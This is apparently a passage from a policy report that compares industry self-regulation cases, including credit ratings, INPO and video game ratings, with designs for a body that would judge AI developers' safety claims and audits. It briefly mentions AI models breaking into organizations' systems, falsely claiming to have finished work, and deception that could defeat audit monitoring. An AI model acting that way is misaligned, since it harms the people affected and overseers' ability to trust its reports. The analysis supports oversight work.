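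One S&P analyst complained in an email that staff had to "massage" mortgage figures "to preserve market share". In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that predicted much higher default rates, but it didn't use it to recheck securities it had already rated. Moody's made the same choice. An AI evaluator that depended on developers for its income would be similarly tempted not to retest models already on sale if it devised a better safety test and suspected they would fail.

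It is hard to say how much of this was due to who paid the agencies. They also had very little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, a problem AI evaluators share. S&P said it regretted not foreseeing the housing crash but that its downgrades hadn't caused the decline in credit quality, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". Four of its members dissented from the report, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

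The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a trial involving 473 plants. Half of them carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

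- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, and those that had polluted most made the biggest reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

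The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they can't say for certain how much each contributed. Gujarat's audit market was also unusually bad, with some audits selling for less than it cost to take the measurements. Still, few studies of self-regulation are nearly as good, and this one suggests that the people who check AI developers' claims would report differently if the developers couldn't choose them.

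### Cigarettes and the threat of a law

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC moved to require health warnings from the start of 1965. Within a month of the FTC's hearings, the cigarette companies announced a voluntary advertising code, according to EBSCO. The code banned health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to run it and gave him the power to fine violators up to $100,000. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) counts nine manufacturers behind the decision.

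On paper, the code was tougher than anything NAD has, because NAD can't fine anyone. But it was also meant to persuade Congress that the industry could regulate itself. In 1965 Congress replaced the FTC's rule with a law that put a milder warning on cigarette packs and barred the agency for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. The code wasn't the only reason, since the industry also had powerful allies in tobacco-growing states.

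In 1954 six tobacco companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which promised to investigate whether smoking was harmful. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes this as the start of a strategy of paying for "endless research, not action". Some of the research was genuine, but as long as it continued, the companies could say the question was still open.

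The comparison with cigarette companies is a little unfair to AI developers, who can truthfully say that the science of alignment is unsettled. They have also disclosed a good deal that makes their products look dangerous, which the cigarette companies didn't. A more useful warning is that developers might propose a self-regulatory body just as a legislature is about to act, in which case legislators would need to ask what they were giving up in exchange for it.

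Cooperation between competitors can also suppress useful information. The FTC brought dozens of cases against cigarette advertisers and negotiated several industry-wide agreements without going to court. Under one 1960 agreement, the companies stopped advertising tar and nicotine levels. This ended some misleading claims, but it also ended advertising that reminded smokers that rival brands might be bad for them. A pact among AI developers not to compare safety records could similarly suppress information about risks.

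### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down based on a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, delegated much of that work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who reviewed their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing made a piece of the plane's flight-control software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. They agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual because they were relying on what Boeing had told them about the earlier version. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

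Aviation had nearly everything the chemical program lacked: a powerful regulator, detailed standards and severe consequences for failure. Its weakness was that reviewers' pay and careers depended on the company they were reviewing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten of these employees reported feeling undue pressure, according to congressional investigators.

Delegation had worked well for decades before that, and flying on US airlines had become extremely safe. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. A government checking frontier models would have the same shortage and would probably also rely on the developers' own staff. The case is a reason to make sure that any such review covers the version customers will get.

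### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants realized that another accident at any plant could close them all, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends teams of experts, some from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant and grade it. Its president has gone through the grades in front of the industry's chief executives, which gives the worst performers a strong reason to improve. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The public doesn't see the grades. This may make staff more willing to admit problems to the inspectors, but it also means outsiders can't check INPO's work.

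The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a nuclear plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of those assessments led to a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO's pressure alone wasn't always enough. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping in the control room. After the shutdown, INPO sent a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives soon left.

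Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

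### Video game ratings

After 1993 Senate hearings on violent video games, senators told the industry to create a rating system or have one imposed on it. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board the next year. Its M rating means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over.

The FTC measured whether shops took the ratings seriously by sending children aged 13 to 16 to buy M-rated games without an adult:

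| Year of survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---:|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2012 | 13% |

In the 2012 survey, 30% of the children could buy an R-rated DVD and 47% could buy a music CD with a parental advisory label. Shops selling games, DVDs and CDs faced the same public worries about children, so general changes in attitudes probably don't explain why shops enforced game ratings so much better.

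These figures measure whether shops refused to sell, not whether the ratings were right or the games harmed anyone. Sales refusals are much easier to police than claims about alignment. The FTC's surveys may also have caused some of the improvement, especially once the FTC began publishing results for individual retail chains.

Publishers can't easily ignore the board's ratings, because console makers won't allow unrated games on their machines and most big shops won't stock them. In 2005 players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene that the publisher hadn't disclosed. The board changed the rating to "adults only", and major retailers pulled the game. The board then told publishers to disclose any such content left on the disc, even if players weren't supposed to reach it. A similar rule could require AI developers to disclose dangerous abilities that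 a model's safeguards block but don't remove.

### What the successes had in common

People who study self-regulation have suggested several conditions for success. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, lists an outside threat to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. Based on the seven cases here, five conditions seem to matter. The entries are rough judgments, and some people would fill in a few of them differently:

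| Case | One firm's failure hurts all | Credible regulator | Violations are visible | Real penalties | Firms can't replace the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| TRUSTe | Little | Little | No | Rarely | No |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Partly | No | Too late | No | No |
| Cigarette code | Yes | Until 1965 | Partly | On paper | No |
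| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly | Yes | Too late | Afterward | No |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Video game ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column omits whether companies pay their evaluator because this doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Nuclear operators fund INPO, and game publishers pay to have their games rated, but they can't switch to a more lenient evaluator, as bond issuers could. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid the evaluators and whether companies could choose them, so it doesn't settle which matters more.

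Seven cases can't establish that all five conditions are necessary, and these seven aren't a fair sample. Trade bodies that keep their members honest get almost no attention, while a failure like that of the credit rating agencies can lead to a Senate investigation. Nash points out that trade associations also tend to adopt environmental codes when the public already distrusts their industry. These cases may therefore make self-regulation look worse than it is.

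The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because industries run many of these programs and publish their own compliance figures. *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children* (2013), a systematic review by Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high compliance with voluntary codes, while independent research repeatedly found a lot of advertising for unhealthy food. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (2017), a systematic review by Noel, Babor and Robaina, reached a similarly negative conclusion. Both reviews cover advertising codes, so they are probably closer to NAD's work than chemical plants are. But they mostly concern how much advertising vulnerable people see, and contain little evidence about whether factual claims are true.

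Research on voluntary environmental programs is more divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found programs quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful. King says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

AI developers share some of the damage when one of them fails. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into real organizations' systems, and a serious enough disaster could bring restrictions on the whole industry. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other. An AI developer that markets itself as the careful choice might gain from a rival's accident.

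Shared damage can also push an industry to improve its image instead of its conduct. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting a common reputation rather than the environment, so a trade association could help its members by changing what people thought of them. A body funded by AI developers might similarly find it easier to agree on reassuring language than on better tests.

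The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a weak backstop for the National Advertising Division (NAD). It can demand a developer's records, but it rarely sues after a referral and has no power like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's to shut down a plant because the operators seem careless. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is closer to what is needed, but the fines are small.

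Violations are easiest to detect when a developer exaggerates a public benchmark score and hardest when it omits information. King and Lenox could study chemical plants only because the law required the plants to report their emissions, and they thought such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public register, and the public learned about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki only because two researchers went looking.

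In AI, cloud providers, app stores, insurers and large corporate customers could fill the role of the console makers and shops, penalizing a developer that ignored a ruling by refusing to deal with it. So far there is little sign that they would. Some of the biggest cloud providers also develop frontier models or own stakes in companies that do, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

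NAD meets the last condition fairly well, because an advertiser facing a challenge can't pick a friendlier judge and the filing fee is the same whoever wins. The evidence is less independent, because developers run most of the tests themselves, as Boeing did, and usually decide which outsiders can test a model before release. A judge with no stake in the outcome would still rely on auditors the developer had chosen, much as the regulator in Gujarat did before the experiment.

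## How a body for judging AI claims could be designed

Auditors in Gujarat became much more honest after researchers stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. A body for judging AI claims could likewise pick the testers itself. It would also need money, access to the models, the right to publish its findings and a way to penalize developers that ignore them. Several existing organizations meet some of these requirements, but none meets them all.

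### Existing and proposed institutions

The AI industry has had its own non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. Its member companies fund it and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It identifies good safety practices and supports research and standards. Under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members share information such as ways to get past a model's safeguards.

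The Forum doesn't claim the power to judge its members' public statements. It would be poorly suited to judging them, because everyone on its board represents a company that a ruling could help or hurt. It could still help write test standards, which is already part of its job.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that wants outside audits of frontier AI to become universal, as its co-founder Miles Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. It accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AVERI has no right to inspect developers' models and can't penalize anyone. Its main contribution so far is a detailed plan for how auditing could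 work.

That plan is in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four levels of audit. The costs are the researchers' own very uncertain estimates:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few private documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
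| 2. Moderate | Months | More of the system's workings; incident records; staff | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

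Auditors can already perform level 1 audits, and the researchers want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level 1 audit would cost roughly four to seven times NAD's highest filing fee, which is too much to spend on every disputed slogan.

Several governments are interested in independent verification organizations (IVOs), private testers that a government approves. California's law on IVOs creates a voluntary system. The governor approved it on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says IVOs will have to show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. A companion law sets up a state registry and bars unregistered auditors from auditing AI, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for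 third-party audits*.

Illinois went further by requiring frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must get access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026), which also describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and large developers would hire them.

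Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs) and takes no corporate donations. Separation would help, but in Illinois and under the federal draft, the builder still hires the tester. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may go easy on a developer to win future work, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. In other industries, a common warning sign is an auditor getting more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. There are so few frontier developers that AI auditors could struggle to stay below those thresholds.

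IVOs would also check compliance with laws and safety standards rather than the accuracy of a developer's claims. In an analysis written before the state's bill passed, the California State Assembly defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system follows state law or meets a safety standard. A developer could pass both checks and still make exaggerated claims on its sales page.

Another option is to add technical panels to NAD. NAD can already consult outside experts, so the main change would be a standing pool of them, assigned at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. The experts would decide whether a test measured what the developer said it measured and whether chance could explain the result. NAD's staff would still decide how a reader would understand the claim.

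Finding impartial experts would be hard, since many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. NAD could use the same rule but should probably extend it to shares in the company's rivals.

| Institution | Who pays | Access to models | Power to publish | Sanctions |
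|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | What members choose to share | Its own reports | None over members' claims |
| AVERI | Donors | What developers allow | Its own research | None |
| Illinois auditors | The developer they audit | All necessary materials | State law sets the rules | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| NAD with technical panels | Filing fees and partner companies, plus a new fund | What the parties submit | Yes | Referral to a government agency |

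The most promising arrangement probably combines the last two. Auditors would supply evidence that NAD can't get itself, and NAD would compare that evidence with the developer's public claims.

### Which statements to cover

If the body covered only conventional advertisements, a developer could move a doubtful claim from its sales page to its system card. That is a good reason to cover any public statement about what a model can do or how safe it is. But developers might then publish less in their system cards, so the body could exempt any finding published with its method and data, and judge only the broader conclusions the developer draws from it.

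The body should also require each claim to identify the model, the version and the safeguards, because a reader who sees "our AI is safe" can't tell which model the company means. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can be right about a company's flagship product and miss a riskier model that its staff use internally.

### A dated file for each claim

US law already requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims before making them. Requiring AI developers to keep a dated file for each factual claim would mostly make compliance easier to check. The file would contain the claim's exact wording, the version tested, and every relevant test the developer ran, including those that went badly. Ideally, the developer would record its criteria for success before seeing any results.

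The main drawback of requiring developers to keep a file of evidence for their claims is that employees might avoid putting their doubts in writing, because a customer's lawyers could demand the file in a lawsuit. Developers could also treat the rule as a formality and compile long files for weak claims. These are reasons to limit the rule to specific claims about performance and safety, but it is still worth having because a developer with no file would have trouble proving what it knew on launch day.

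Each file should also state when the evidence expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that tested a model without email access and later added it would need to retest the model or change the claim.

### Examining confidential evidence

NAD lets advertisers keep secrets from challengers, but not the reverse. A neutral expert could examine both sides' material without passing it on.

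Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", people who may see the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where they could exploit them. Similarly, an expert could work at the developer's offices or on a monitored laptop. Software can also let testers and developers hide their material from each other, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The developer would have to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them.

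The drawback is that a rival's researchers might notice a flaw that the neutral expert misses. The challenger could at least suggest questions for the expert to ask, and see a summary of the answers.

If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the body could assume that the missing evidence would have weakened the developer's claim. Financial auditors already have a version of this rule. Some refusals are legitimate, such as when a document would help someone make a weapon, so Brundage and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access.

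### Who may complain

Almost nobody outside industry complains to NAD, so a body meant to catch underclaiming would have to make complaining easier for researchers and the public. It might then get a lot of complaints from people who just dislike AI. Requiring each complaint to quote a statement and give some evidence that it is misleading should filter out most of these.

Employees are the hardest case because they know the most but also face the greatest risk if they report a problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and even bounties at the higher audit levels. It would be unfair to rule against a developer on the word of someone it can't question, but the body could use an anonymous tip to decide what to look for and then open its own case, as NAD does when it monitors advertising.

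### A duty to correct understatements

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored low on a hacking test, and a month later its staff find a prompt that doubles the score. Under a duty to correct, the developer would have to tell the body within, say, 72 hours and amend the published score within 15 days, but it could withhold the prompt. The same rule would apply if an incident made an earlier statement misleading.

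This duty would cover half-truths, but a developer that never published a hacking score would have nothing to correct. The body would therefore need a separate list of topics that developers must address at every launch.

A bigger problem is that a developer whose duty depends on what it knows could avoid awkward corrections by testing less after launch. The body would have to require new tests after certain events, such as a major update or a serious incident. It would also need a threshold for which corrections are significant enough to publish, or readers would get many minor corrections and ignore the important ones.

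### Penalties and automatic referral

A developer that ignores a ruling should lose more than it gained from the claim, but fines may not achieve this. Illinois can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the smallest that must hire an auditor, and they are trivial for the largest developers. A private body could fine only companies that had agreed to let it, and bigger fines would give them more reason to refuse or sue.

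Other penalties could work better. The body could require a correction as prominent as the original claim, so a developer would have to correct a misleading headline in a launch post with another headline. Governments could refuse to buy models from developers that ignored the body's rulings, which would fit with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to include audits in government purchasing rules.

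Under automatic referral, NAD would send a case to the government whenever a developer missed a deadline to comply. This would protect NAD from pressure to spare an important company. It would also send trivial delays to agencies that already act on few referrals, so a short grace period makes sense. NAD should also refer a developer that complies each time but then makes nearly the same claim about its next model. Sending each case to state attorneys general as well as the FTC would make it harder for a developer to escape enforcement through political connections in Washington.

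### One claim from start to finish

To see how this might work, take an invented claim from a launch post: "Independent tests show our model cannot meaningfully help build a biological weapon." A biosecurity researcher complains that the claim is too strong. The body starts with the wording:

| Words in the claim | What a reader would probably understand | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent" | The developer didn't control the tests | The contract, including who paid and who could block publication |
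| "tests show" | Specialists would consider the matter settled | Methods that specialists accept, and all the results |
| "our model" | The product on sale | Tests of that version, with safeguards on and off |
| "cannot" | Nobody could get this help from it | Skilled testers trying hard to get the help |
| "meaningfully help" | It adds little to what people could already find | A comparison with people who don't have the model |
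| "build a biological weapon" | Any stage of the work | Tests of every important stage |

The developer hands over its file. It had paid an outside laboratory to run a three-week trial with the model's safeguards on. The laboratory randomly assigned 40 people with no scientific training to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model, then gave them a harmless stand-in planning exercise designed by specialists. Three of the 20 people without the model produced a workable plan, compared with five of the 20 who had it.

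The developer reads this as showing no real difference, because chance could easily explain a gap of two people. But the trial was also far too small to show that the model *doesn't* help. The success rate was 10 percentage points higher with the model, and the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about 15 percentage points to an increase of 35. At the upper end, the model would more than triple the success rate, from 15% to 50%. Even if the model gave no help, the laboratory would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point increase.

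The panel also finds an internal test in the file. With the safeguards off, the model answered specialist questions about as well as trained biologists did. The developer hadn't mentioned this result. It doesn't prove that the model could help someone build a weapon, but it makes the word "cannot" misleading, because people sometimes get past safeguards.

A level 1 audit couldn't have rescued the word "cannot", since auditors at that level may miss abilities that take skill to draw out. Brundage and colleagues give a more modest example of what such an audit could conclude about hacking, that auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" in three weeks of testing. The body might accept similar wording here:

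> In October 2026, we paid an outside laboratory to test this model with its safeguards on. In a trial of 40 people with no scientific training, the laboratory found no statistically significant improvement in their plans for a stand-in task. The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit and did not include trained biologists. With its safeguards off, the model did much better on our own tests of specialist knowledge.

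The developer would probably delete the claim rather than print that in its marketing. Customers would no longer see a false reassurance, but they wouldn't learn about the internal test unless the developer had a duty to disclose it.

The body's experts might also be wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one, and nobody can safely check which.

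### Could rivals break the law by judging each other?

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and AI developers already face a lawsuit over one alleged agreement. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case centers on an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

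The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. A body that judged whether claims were true would not limit how fast anyone developed a model. It should help competition, because customers can choose better when advertisements are accurate.

The risk would be much greater if developers' own employees decided the cases. They could demand evidence that only the largest companies can afford and keep smaller rivals from advertising that their models are safe. They would also see confidential results from unreleased models. If the developers agreed to stop doing business with a company that ignored a ruling, that could look like an illegal boycott.

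The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from government agencies would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Both points also apply to a body that would decide how much evidence a safety claim needs, although the question wasn't about advertising.

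One of the experts also doubted that the law allows courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers. A professional society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Court rejected that argument. So a body for judging AI claims should defend itself by arguing that it stops companies from winning customers with false claims, rather than that safety justifies less competition.

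There is currently little official guidance on cooperation between competitors. The government withdrew its main guidelines, which dated from 2000, and in February 2026 asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would be useful, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

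Congress looks unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption. Senators tried to add a narrow one for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate that way. The FTC's chairman has questioned whether the companies are sincere in asking for both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

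A well-designed body probably doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for collective safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. NAD has let rivals challenge each other's claims for decades while keeping an advertiser's direct competitors off its appeal panels. A body for AI claims could do the same. It could also publish its standards of proof, apply them to every developer and stay out of decisions about when to release a model.

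### Would developers say less?

The harder objection is that strict policing would make developers publish less. Nobody has policed AI developers' claims strictly enough to show how much less they would publish, but their lawyers would surely notice that a 200-page system card gives critics far more to challenge than a price and a benchmark table.

The obvious answer is to make some disclosure compulsory. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

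This works fairly well for the invented claim about biological weapons. The developer could delete the sentence from its launch post, but it would still have to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks, which would presumably include biological weapons. An auditor could easily fault a summary that left out the test with the safeguards off. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should confirm that a company's published summary of an audit is fair, and a state could require the same for summaries of risk assessments.

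It works much less well for a claim like "our best-aligned model yet". If the body challenged the test behind that claim, the developer could stop publishing the test and switch to a vaguer slogan. Rules about catastrophic risk wouldn't necessarily require the developer to report how often a model deletes the wrong files or falsely claims to have finished its work. Customers would then have less information than before.

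Legislators could require more results, but developers would then aim for good scores on the listed tests, and a long list would soon be out of date. No list could have required much of the most useful information about models' failures, because it came from researchers who found something nobody had thought to ask about.

The body could reduce this problem by promising not to penalize developers for publishing unfavorable results or for honest mistakes they correct quickly. It could reserve penalties for unsupported reassurances and hidden results. Developers might try to exploit this leniency by burying a bold claim in a long, frank report, so the leniency shouldn't cover anything they repeat in a headline or on a sales page.
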